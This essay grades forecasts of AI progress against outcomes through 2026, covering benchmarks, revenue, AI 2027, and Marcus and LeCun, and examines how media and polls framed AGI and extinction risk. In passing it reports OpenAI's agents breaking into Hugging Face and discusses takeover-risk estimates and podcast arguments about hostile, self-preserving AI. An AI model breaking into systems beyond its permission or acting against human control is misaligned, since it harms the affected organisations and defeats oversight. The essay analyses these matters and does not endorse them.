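LEAP's experts were too slow on every question in the table that has a clear result. Their misses are not all equally informative, however.

FrontierMath is a set of hard, original mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the test, released a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Digital Applied (2026) noted that scores then rose across the board, which suggests that some right answers had been marked wrong. The 94% that Todd reports for September is not strictly comparable with a forecast from 2025. But the experts' forecast of 31% was still too low, because the score at the end of 2025 was 41% even before the correction, when the errors were probably holding it down.

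The forecast for work hours missed partly because of bad data. The panelists were told that AI already assisted 2% of work hours, but the researchers who produced that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A forecaster who started from 4.1% would probably have predicted more than 4% for 2025. The panel's median forecasts are 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, and neither has been resolved yet.

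The combined revenue total also mixes two accounting methods. When customers buy access to models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price, while OpenAI counts only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). But the total rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in about eight months, which is fast growth under either method.

Mathematics was the largest surprise. Some panelists gave the Millennium Prize question a low probability because the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Others doubted the technology. One mathematician wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but showed no sign of deep creativity. A more optimistic panelist called the Riemann hypothesis especially well suited to exploration with AI.

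The panel has started to catch up with AI progress, but AI has still advanced faster than the panel predicted. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for the 80% time horizon was meant to cover the rest of 2026, but METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

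AI Digest's respondents did better on benchmarks. Their FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, although they made it earlier in the year than LEAP's experts did. Their forecasts were too high for SWE-Bench Verified, too low for Cybench, and too low for revenue by nearly half. They also overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

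Within this group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted short-term progress about as accurately as people who expected them later. A person can predict next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about what those scores imply. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil disagree more about how much benchmark scores mean than about how fast they will rise.

### Kokotajlo and the AI 2027 team

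Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Williams (2026) doubts that superintelligence is imminent but writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the story has held up "surprisingly well", citing an evaluation on the forum LessWrong.

The story got some things wrong. Kokotajlo expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts in 2025, but a Meta system was already playing it at a high level in 2022. Scoring a story is also partly subjective, because somebody has to decide which sentences were predictions and which were narrative detail. And people still discuss this story because it did well, but have mostly forgotten the scenarios from 2021 that failed, so one success among an unknown number of attempts is weaker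 evidence than it looks.

AI 2027 makes more numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these with what happened and concluded in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, after more data came in, they raised their estimate to about 75%.

A slower pace stretches the calendar. AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, about 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before its end. At 65% of the pace, those intervals become

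21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

so the runaway progress that the story places in 2027 would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February the two men thought that even the first range was too early, because they expected computing power and staff at the AI companies to grow more slowly, and they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

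Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by grouping their predictions into categories and averaging those. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. They overestimated progress on programming benchmarks, predicting 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 when the best actual score was 74.5%. They also overestimated how much AI would be speeding up research. They underestimated revenue, slightly at first and by much more later. They predicted $18 billion for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The scenario has the largest company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

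The forecasters scored their prediction for time horizons in two ways. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph they had shared, which titotal found had not come from the model. People who followed the forecast in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 seems the fairer score.

In all these assessments, the team graded its own work, and outside grading is scarce. Todd's figure of 70 to 90% for the pace is the team's own August estimate. The closest to an independent check is the AI 2025 survey, because all participants answered the same questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st among 413 ranked participants, which puts them in the top 4% and the top 10%. Cotra came third. The AI Futures Project helped write the analysis of that survey, so the check is not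 fully independent, but a scoring error would have affected every participant.

Some older forecasts from the risk researchers were wrong. In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, but the United States now has more radiologists than it did then. The archive lists only failed and open predictions, so we can't use it to work out how often anyone was right.

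### Marcus and LeCun

Marcus publishes a list of predictions most years. For 2024 he expected several companies to match GPT-4, a price war, no robust solution to hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and no massive advance. The first three predictions came true. The fourth seemed right until December, when OpenAI's o3 scored far higher than earlier models on Chollet's first ARC test.

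He also said that AGI would not arrive in 2025, and it did not. He said the same of 2026, which has less than a month left. These predictions were correct but fairly easy. They distinguish him from company leaders who had promised more, but less so from most risk researchers.

Those leaders have often been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September and counted only one, the Olympiad gold medal, as a hit. The misses included Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. Amodei's prediction now looks more premature than wrong, since Narayanan accepts that AI writes nearly all the code on many teams.

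Marcus's claim that LLMs are unreliable has held up best. Cotra's review of her own forecasts gives it some support, though she expects AI to advance quickly. In January 2026 she named five tasks she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five she thought it probably would not. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her scores as of mid-August. AI had already solved the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, and had in spirit produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, which she had given only a 20% chance. But she could find no clear case of an agent organizing a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, which she had thought 80% likely by December, and organizing a wedding was far out of reach. She blamed agents' poor reliability and judgment, which is close to what Marcus has said for years.

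Marcus's claims about a wall have done much worse. The 2022 headline cannot be scored under the dating rule, but anyone who took it as advice about the next few years would have been badly misled, because those years brought GPT-4, reasoning models and AI that solves famous mathematical problems. His theory of what neural networks cannot do also led him to a definite prediction that can be scored, and it failed. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd, but about 14 months later AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

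LeCun bet in June 2023 that systems that people could steer more easily would replace LLMs within five years. About 70% of that time has passed, and LLMs are still the basis of the leading systems. The two largest companies selling them more than tripled their revenue in the first eight months of 2026. LeCun could still win, but the new systems would have to displace a very large industry by mid-2028.

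### Two bets, one of them real

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars that it would not. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level" by the end of 2027, and Marcus again offered to bet a million dollars against it. According to Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Musk had not answered either offer by early September. If Musk had accepted the 2024 offer, Marcus would almost certainly have won.

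Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepted a bet from Gary Marcus at the end of 2024 on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Ordinary people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Others need exceptional talent, such as writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays or making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI succeeds, and Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice if it doesn't.

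At those stakes, Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning, p, satisfies

2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. He may have accepted poor odds to make a point, so the stakes don't prove that he was 91% confident. He can also afford to miss only two tasks, so failing at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries would be enough to lose. The mathematics of 2026 helps him with the last of these if the judges count it as science, but not with the other two. The bet has a little over a year to run, and Marcus could win it even if AI were doing most office work by then.

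### Todd's verdict and how he reached it

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. He ranked the superforecasters and the public worst and the experts somewhat better. He found company leaders a little too optimistic, and his rule of thumb was that what they promised in six months took between six and 18 months. He said that he had underestimated AI too. In August 2025 he had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-level problem by December 2027.

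The table above mostly supports Todd's conclusion on benchmarks and revenue, but his method favors that conclusion. A forecast can be proved too low before its deadline, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline passes. By September 2026, a score of 94% had already shown that the LEAP experts' forecast of 75% for 2030 was too low. If the score had been 45%, it would have been too early to call the forecast too high. Underestimates will therefore make up a larger share of the misses in a review done halfway through than in the final one. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, but he could not count it as a miss in October.

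His choice of subjects also matters, because benchmarks and the income of AI companies are where AI has done best. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor would stress this part of the record, because their argument was always about the gap between AI's capabilities and their effects.

The recent tendency to underestimate AI progress may be specific to an unusual 18 months. Progress sped up after 2024, and Todd explains that many forecasters, including him, had assumed it would fall partway back to the older trend. Earlier forecasts did not always underestimate AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey with what had happened by 2023 and judged the surveyed researchers "just right" overall. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of an earlier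 Metaculus tournament found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated it on other measures.

The judgment on company leaders depends most on which of their promises are counted. The rule of six to 18 months fits Amodei's claim about code reasonably well. It does not fit Musk, who in 2024 expected AI smarter than any human in under two years and in 2026 was still waiting for something similar. Hit rates alone are not enough to judge forecasters, because they can raise their rates by predicting only likely things. The State of AI Report counts 33 hits and 13 partial hits among its 69 forecasts since 2018, compared with a hit rate of one in five on the Ledger's list. The Ledger was bound to find more failures because it collects the loudest claims.

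### Why this record does not settle the danger

Risk researchers as a group have forecast AI's capabilities better than the superforecasters and better than Marcus. Their record is a good reason to take their dates more seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept their estimates of catastrophe, which also depend on whether training gives AI the wrong goals and whether people could correct it. Someone can be very good at extrapolating test scores without having any special knowledge of either question. Williams grants that people who expect superintelligence soon are right about the direction of AI, but says that this leaves open how fast and how far it will go.

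The AI 2025 survey came closest to testing forecasts of danger. It asked participants whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so even a group worried about AI underestimated how soon a model could help a novice with such weapons. However, the ratings describe what a model could do if misused, not how often anyone has misused one.

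Forecasts of a takeover are almost impossible to score while nothing happens. In November 2026 Christiano put the risk over the following year nearer to 10% than to 1%. If the year passes safely, a person who said 1% gave that outcome a 99% chance, and a person who said 10% gave it 90%. The evidence then favors the first person by

0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

to 1, which is barely anything. It would take about 24 such years to build up odds of ten to one against the more worried forecaster. If a takeover did happen, the same calculation would favor that forecaster by ten to one at once.

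## How news, magazines, podcasts and video shaped the debate

Most people learned about AGI from news stories, magazine covers, podcasts and videos, and few have read a timeline model or a survey of AI researchers. Journalists and producers had to choose whom to quote and which number to put in the headline. Some critics accuse journalists of spreading panic about extinction, and others of repeating company publicity. Researchers have counted enough articles to check both accusations, at least for coverage up to 2024.

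### What researchers have counted

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the widest count in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles on AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles that reported some harm or risk and to sort those harms into categories. One article could fall into several categories.

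| Kind of risk | Share of articles reporting a harm or risk |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category covers loss of control as well as extinction, yet only about one article in 14 mentioned it. As a share of all the articles they gathered, that is

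0.0724 × 16,312 / 42,853 ≈ 2.8%

This seems to conflict with Techdirt's *2023*, a commentary claiming that existential risk, backed by the effective altruism movement, "took over" AI media coverage that year. The claim could still be true of a few weeks or of front pages, because the count combines nearly three years and gives a cover story the same weight as a passing mention. Other searches show a surge. The Conversation reported that 2023 was the first year in which more newspaper articles about an "apocalypse" touched on AI than on nuclear war. A blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news database on 8 June 2023 and found over 2,000 articles that linked AI with "existential risk".

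The 7.2% figure is also approximate. Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 examples and found that it had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so free outlets are overrepresented.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, looked at American coverage more closely. About 20% of the American articles discussed the safety of AI systems. In these, left-leaning outlets tended to write about weak products, such as a chatbot with guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets tended to write about AI powerful enough to annihilate humanity. The 20% figure includes both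 kinds of story, not only those about extinction.

The charge that journalists rely on companies has better support. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined AI coverage in *The New York Times* from January to March 2024. Of the people the newspaper quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of the people it mentioned came from civil society groups. Its reporters called company staff "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

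The effect of this reliance on the coverage is less clear. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzed 208 articles that three leading American newspapers published in the year to June 2022. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers. Since 2023, however, company leaders have also been among the best-known people warning of extinction. Barakat's 67% includes both executives who were selling a product and any who were frightened of one, so a newspaper could quote companies heavily and still alarm its readers.

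Findings on AI hype conflict partly because researchers measure different things, and coverage can become more worried while remaining positive overall. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic slant. Vicsek and colleagues list later work that found more emphasis on risks after ChatGPT, including *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), a study of 5,846 articles.

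João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage of AI in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that journalists there hyped AI less than critics assume, but wrote as if its effects were unavoidable and only their direction was uncertain. They often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks this served the large technology companies and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for resistance. Treating AI's effects as unavoidable also makes one side of the debate about timing look settled, although skeptics dispute whether and when AGI will arrive.

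*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that research on this scale is still scarce. The counts described here end by 2024, before AI 2027 appeared. They sort articles by topic, tone or source, and they don't show how often journalists gave a date for AGI without defining it. The only evidence on that question comes from individual cases.

### What the public believes

Our World in Data notes that polls repeating the same question for years are also rare. One of the few on extinction is by the polling company YouGov (2023), which asked 20,810 American adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) asked again that November, and YouGov (2025) reported two further results.

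| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| March 2025 | | | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

The share of Americans concerned about extinction was no higher after two years of open letters, magazine covers and podcasts than in the spring of 2023. YouGov's first poll came after the pause letter, so concern may already have been high by April of that year.

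The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. Yet up to 2024, right-leaning outlets had given existential risk slightly more space. If reading about extinction were the main cause of concern, conservatives' concern should have risen too. Party politics may explain more, since President Trump has dismissed the warnings.

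Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT's release changed what people read about AI and also gave them a chatbot to try, so these figures can't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of using the chatbot.

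Three American polls from 2026 show how much the results depend on the question asked. Jain's *NEW POLL* (2026) reports one by the magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another, which the polling firm Public First ran for Politico. The third is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

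| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May to June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First, September | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Some of the increase between early summer and September may be real, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But Public First and Quinnipiac polled in the same month and got results ten points apart. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could truthfully say that extinction is unlikely, that the risk is moderate and that they are very concerned.

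Headline writers also changed the wording. Public First had asked people to judge a risk, and of the 63%, 17 points thought destruction "almost certain", 20 called the risk significant and 26 called it moderate. The Express Tribune's headline kept the word "risk". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) changed it to fear, and two days later Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) changed it to terror. Only 37% had put the risk above moderate, and the reported answers did not measure terror.

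The Argument understated voters' concern when it wrote that 25% of them "think AI could end humanity and don't care". Those voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues. Someone who ranks rent and health care first may still care about AI. Even so, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, so the fear has had little effect on political priorities.

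Most of these polls don't measure whether people expect AGI soon. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked separately about extinction within 10 years, extinction within 50 years and AI more intelligent than people, according to its summary (Rethink Priorities), but few others have done so. In October 2025, YouGov found that 61% of Americans thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", but Android Central (2025) reported the same poll as showing that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. Respondents could call several incompatible futures "somewhat likely", so neither answer is a firm forecast. A weaker AI could also destroy humanity if people misused it, and Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents.

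In Public First's poll, 26% of respondents agreed with the charge that AI company leaders' warnings are marketing, while about half thought the leaders were sincere. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. Many people evidently believe the leaders are frightened but don't trust them to deal with the danger.

### What one article can do

Polls over time cannot separate the effect of media coverage from the effect of other events. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, tried to measure that effect directly. It showed each of 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos and asked before and after how likely AI was to cause human extinction. It also asked how concerned they were, on a scale from 0 to 10.

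| Article or video | Rise in average estimated chance of extinction | Rise in average concern |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, essay by Yudkowsky | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, interview with Russell | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Marcus | 9 points | 1.3 |
| The Economist, on AI going rogue | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| TIME, essay by Barten and Yampolskiy | About 4 points | 1.3 |
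| Fox News, article on Hinton | About 4 points | 0.9 |

Marcus, who doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI, raised the estimates almost as much as Yudkowsky did. Viewers who heard him call for a pause evidently concluded that AI was dangerous, regardless of what they learned about his doubts on timing.

The ranking itself means little. Only 50 people saw each item. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two items by

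√2 × 20 / √50 = 4 points

The Observatory had no comparison group, since seven groups of 50 account for all 350 participants. People who have just read about extinction can also guess what answers the researcher hopes for. The Observatory tested participants immediately, so the results don't show whether anyone still felt the same a month later.

The Observatory's two rounds of surveys suggest that more people were coming to see AI as an extinction risk. Before reading anything, 6.9% of participants in December 2022 named AI among three possible causes of extinction within a century, compared with 12.3% in April 2023. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%. Most participants in the second group still did not name AI, even though at least 80% of them knew of ChatGPT.

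The larger distraction experiments of 2024 tested whether warnings about future AI catastrophe make readers neglect present harms, and found little evidence that they do. The University of Zurich's press office chose a different result for its headline, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025). The Observatory listed podcasts, documentaries and long-term effects as subjects for future research, and there is still no good measurement of how years of such material affect an audience.

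### Who got space in 2023

At the end of March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's essay *The Only Way to Deal With the Threat From AI? Shut It Down*, which the Observatory later tested. He wrote that if superhuman AI were built under present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs, which governments would enforce by bombing data centers if necessary. He gave no year for superhuman AI. TIME gave one of the most alarmed people in the field a whole essay to explain why the danger did not depend on a date, whereas a news story would probably have given him a sentence and then quoted somebody who disagreed.

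TIME's June cover was much cruder, with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY" and the letters A and I picked out in "humanity". Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes the cover and complains that reporters seldom explained how far two communities, rationalists and effective altruists, had shaped the discussion of AI risk. That would have been useful for readers to know, just as it is useful to know that a source works for an AI company. But the communities' influence doesn't explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, and being well organized doesn't make a community wrong.

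That same month, British newspapers reported that an adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. This was a claim about what AI might be capable of, and it could come true without AGI or human extinction, for example through a weapon somebody made with AI's help. A hurried reader could easily have taken it as a prediction that humanity had two years left.

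Science magazines gave more room to the opposite view. In June, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that talk of extinction suited technology companies and made it harder to regulate the damage AI was already doing. This was mainly an argument about priorities. It would hold whether AGI was five years away or fifty, so it could not establish whether the warnings were true.

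*Scientific American* published essays on both sides. In May, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt warned that AI would soon begin improving itself too fast for people to control. In August, Bender and Hanna urged readers to focus on real harms instead of what they considered hype about the end of humanity. Hunt tied the danger to rapid progress, so readers who doubted that progress had a reason to dismiss his warning. Bender and Hanna's case was open to a similar objection because it relied partly on AI being much less capable than its makers claimed.

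The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, had to decide whether AI belonged with nuclear war and climate change. Its editor, John Mecklin, had said the year before that it covered "the most important things first and most strongly", because without a civilization the other issues would not matter. In *Q&A* (2023), an interview with the *Columbia Journalism Review*, he did not endorse the new warnings about AI but said they would be useful if they led governments to start managing it. He said the scientists and policy experts who set the clock had discussed how much specialists disagreed about whether and when AGI would arrive.

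Mecklin also defended publishing conflicting opinions. One of his writers had reported that some observers thought the extinction warnings were a distraction, and had quoted Bender, while the *Bulletin*'s chief executive had just co-written a *Newsweek* article headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". Mecklin's rule of putting existential threats first is clear for nuclear weapons, which exist, but to apply it to AI an editor must first decide, or at least guess, whether AI is such a threat.

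### Companies against academics in 2025

By 2025, many journalists presented the debate more simply. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), a March story for the news agency AFP, contrasted company leaders who said AGI was close with researchers who saw such claims as marketing. Altman wrote that such systems were "coming into view", and Amodei said AGI could arrive as early as 2026. The researchers included LeCun and Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt. The story also cited the AAAI survey, in which about three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI.

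The people in the story did not fit this division very well. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the largest companies in the field. Hinton and Bengio, the best-known academics who warn about AI, appeared partway through as exceptions. Readers were also likely to take the AAAI survey as evidence that AGI was far off, although the survey had not asked when AGI would arrive.

Barfield did quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge academic who separated the two questions. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that even if AGI came much later than Altman and Amodei expected, people should plan for it, as they would if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030. He also offered an innocent explanation for the split, that people who are optimistic about present methods are more likely to join companies that use them. This explanation is one of the best points in the story, but it came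 near the end, after Kersting had accused the companies of exaggerating the danger to make others depend on them.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that talk of super-AI provokes an "immune reaction" in politicians and the public because it sounds like science fiction. If so, leaving out the strangest claims would make a story more believable, but readers would not learn what AI risk researchers actually fear.

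*MIT Technology Review* made a more deliberate attempt at balance that December with a package called "Hype Correction". Its main theme was that expectations had run ahead of what AI could do, but it also let risk researchers respond in interviews, under the headline "The AI doomers feel undeterred". Placing the interviews in this package still suggested that disappointing products were a problem for people who fear AI as well as for people who sell it. Weak products are some evidence that AGI is further away, but they are hardly evidence about whether people could control it.

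### How 2034 became Kokotajlo's date for AGI

In January 2026, news stories reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast back to 2034. Nine months later, on 12 October, a news site repeated the claim in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). Voss first writes that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034, but a few lines later puts autonomous coding systems in the early 2030s and superintelligence, a different milestone, around 2034.

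Only the second version fits the record. In November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, and in January his median for an automated coder was late 2029. He thinks such a coder would greatly speed up research, so it would be odd for him to expect one in 2029 but AGI not until five years later. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, comes after AGI in all of the team's forecasts. The 2034 date may not have been Kokotajlo's own, since "early 2030s" for automated coding matches Lifland's median of early 2032 better than his.

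The starting point was wrong as well, because 2027 had been the scenario's year and not Kokotajlo's median, which was 2028. Comparing like with like, his median for AGI had moved by two years:

2030 − 2028 = 2 years, against the reported 2034 − 2027 = 7 years

The reported delay came from comparing the most likely year for one milestone in the earlier forecast with the median year for a different milestone in the later one. Either difference alone would have made the delay look longer than it was.

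By October, Voss's article was also wrong about the direction in which Kokotajlo's forecasts were moving. A reader would have thought he was becoming more relaxed, but he had grown more worried during the year. In April, under the heading "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", he and his colleagues had brought their median forecasts for AI as good as top experts forward by about a year and a half. He shortened his forecasts again in August.

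A reporter could have caught this by asking which milestone the date was for, whether it was a median, and when he had made the forecast. The last question matters most now that the team revises its numbers every few months. An AI forecaster changing his mind is news the first time, but few editors would run the story again each quarter, so the January version stayed in circulation.

### Old remarks beside new results

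Voss repeated two other pieces of old evidence. One was the AAAI survey, which was new when AFP cited it in March 2025. By October 2026, respondents' views of "current approaches" were more than a year and a half old, and most of the results that might have changed them had come out after the survey.

The other was Chollet's 2024 remark that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years, which circulated widely again that October. Voss gave the year but used the remark to support the idea that experts were pushing back their AGI forecasts, although Chollet had since moved his closer.

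The same article reports a test result that is hard to reconcile with the quotation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet's newest test, in its standard setup. The leading models had scored below 1% in March. OpenAI had publicized a score of 99.9%, from a setup adapted to its model. Voss focused on the gap between those two GPT-6 Astra scores, which is a fair warning about company figures. But the rise from below 1% to 62.7% in about half a year is at least as important for judging how close AGI is.

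Headlines about the Riemann hypothesis in November raised a different problem, how to divide the credit between a mathematician and an AI. Yates wrote that AI "may have helped solve" the most famous problem in mathematics. Marcus, who doubts LLMs, wrote that Levent Alpöge had solved it "with the help of Claude". Aaronson, who has lost patience with the doubters, credited the proof to "the stochastic parrots", the critics' old nickname for LLMs. All three described the same joint proof, but someone who read only Marcus's headline would have learned less about AI's abilities, and more about what Alpöge did, than someone who read only Aaronson's.

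### Podcasts, videos and a bestseller

Long interviews leave more room to explain what an estimate assumes, as Christiano did for each of his when he spoke to Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026. A news report of the interview carried the headline "OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%". The headline summarized one of his numbers reasonably, but it omitted the conditions and led with his board role, though he was not speaking as a board member.

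A long interview does not guarantee a careful argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks podcast speakers' remarks on AI risk into chains of reasoning from assumption to conclusion. In one pessimistic chain, which appears five times among four speakers, an AI's mind is so unlike ours that people fail to predict it and it comes to dominate them. In another, which four speakers also used, machines turn hostile and attack their creators, as in the *Terminator* films. Only one speaker argued that an AI's drive to preserve itself would depend on how people designed it, a view close to LeCun's position in the Munk Debate.

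None of these three arguments includes a date, so someone could accept or reject each one without having an opinion on whether AGI will come in 2027. This is easier to notice when a speaker has time to set out the steps.

Videos brought the AI 2027 scenario to people who would never have read it. One by AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has drawn several million views since the summer of 2025. That count includes people who soon stopped watching, so it is a poor measure of how many followed the argument. A dramatization also has to show events happening in particular months, and viewers will remember those dates more easily than a warning that everything might happen up to five times more slowly.

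Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a *New York Times* bestseller in the autumn of 2025. The list ranks books by recent sales without publishing totals, so it doesn't show how many people bought or finished the book. The title is short enough to serve as a headline, and it states the argument as a conditional, with no date. *AI 2027* put a year in its title, and when that year began to look too early, many people treated the danger as postponed, though the forecast had changed only in its dates.

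Some academic readers missed the difference between the two works. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) writes that both assert that superintelligence "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete within the next decade". Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain about the destruction but don't say in which decade it will happen. *AI 2027* gives dates, but people keep control in one of its endings. El Louadi argues that fear of extinction distracts people from the growing power of companies that profit from personal data and own most of the computing power. His argument doesn't depend on the two works sharing a forecast, but a reader who relied on his summary would expect to learn within a decade whether each was right.
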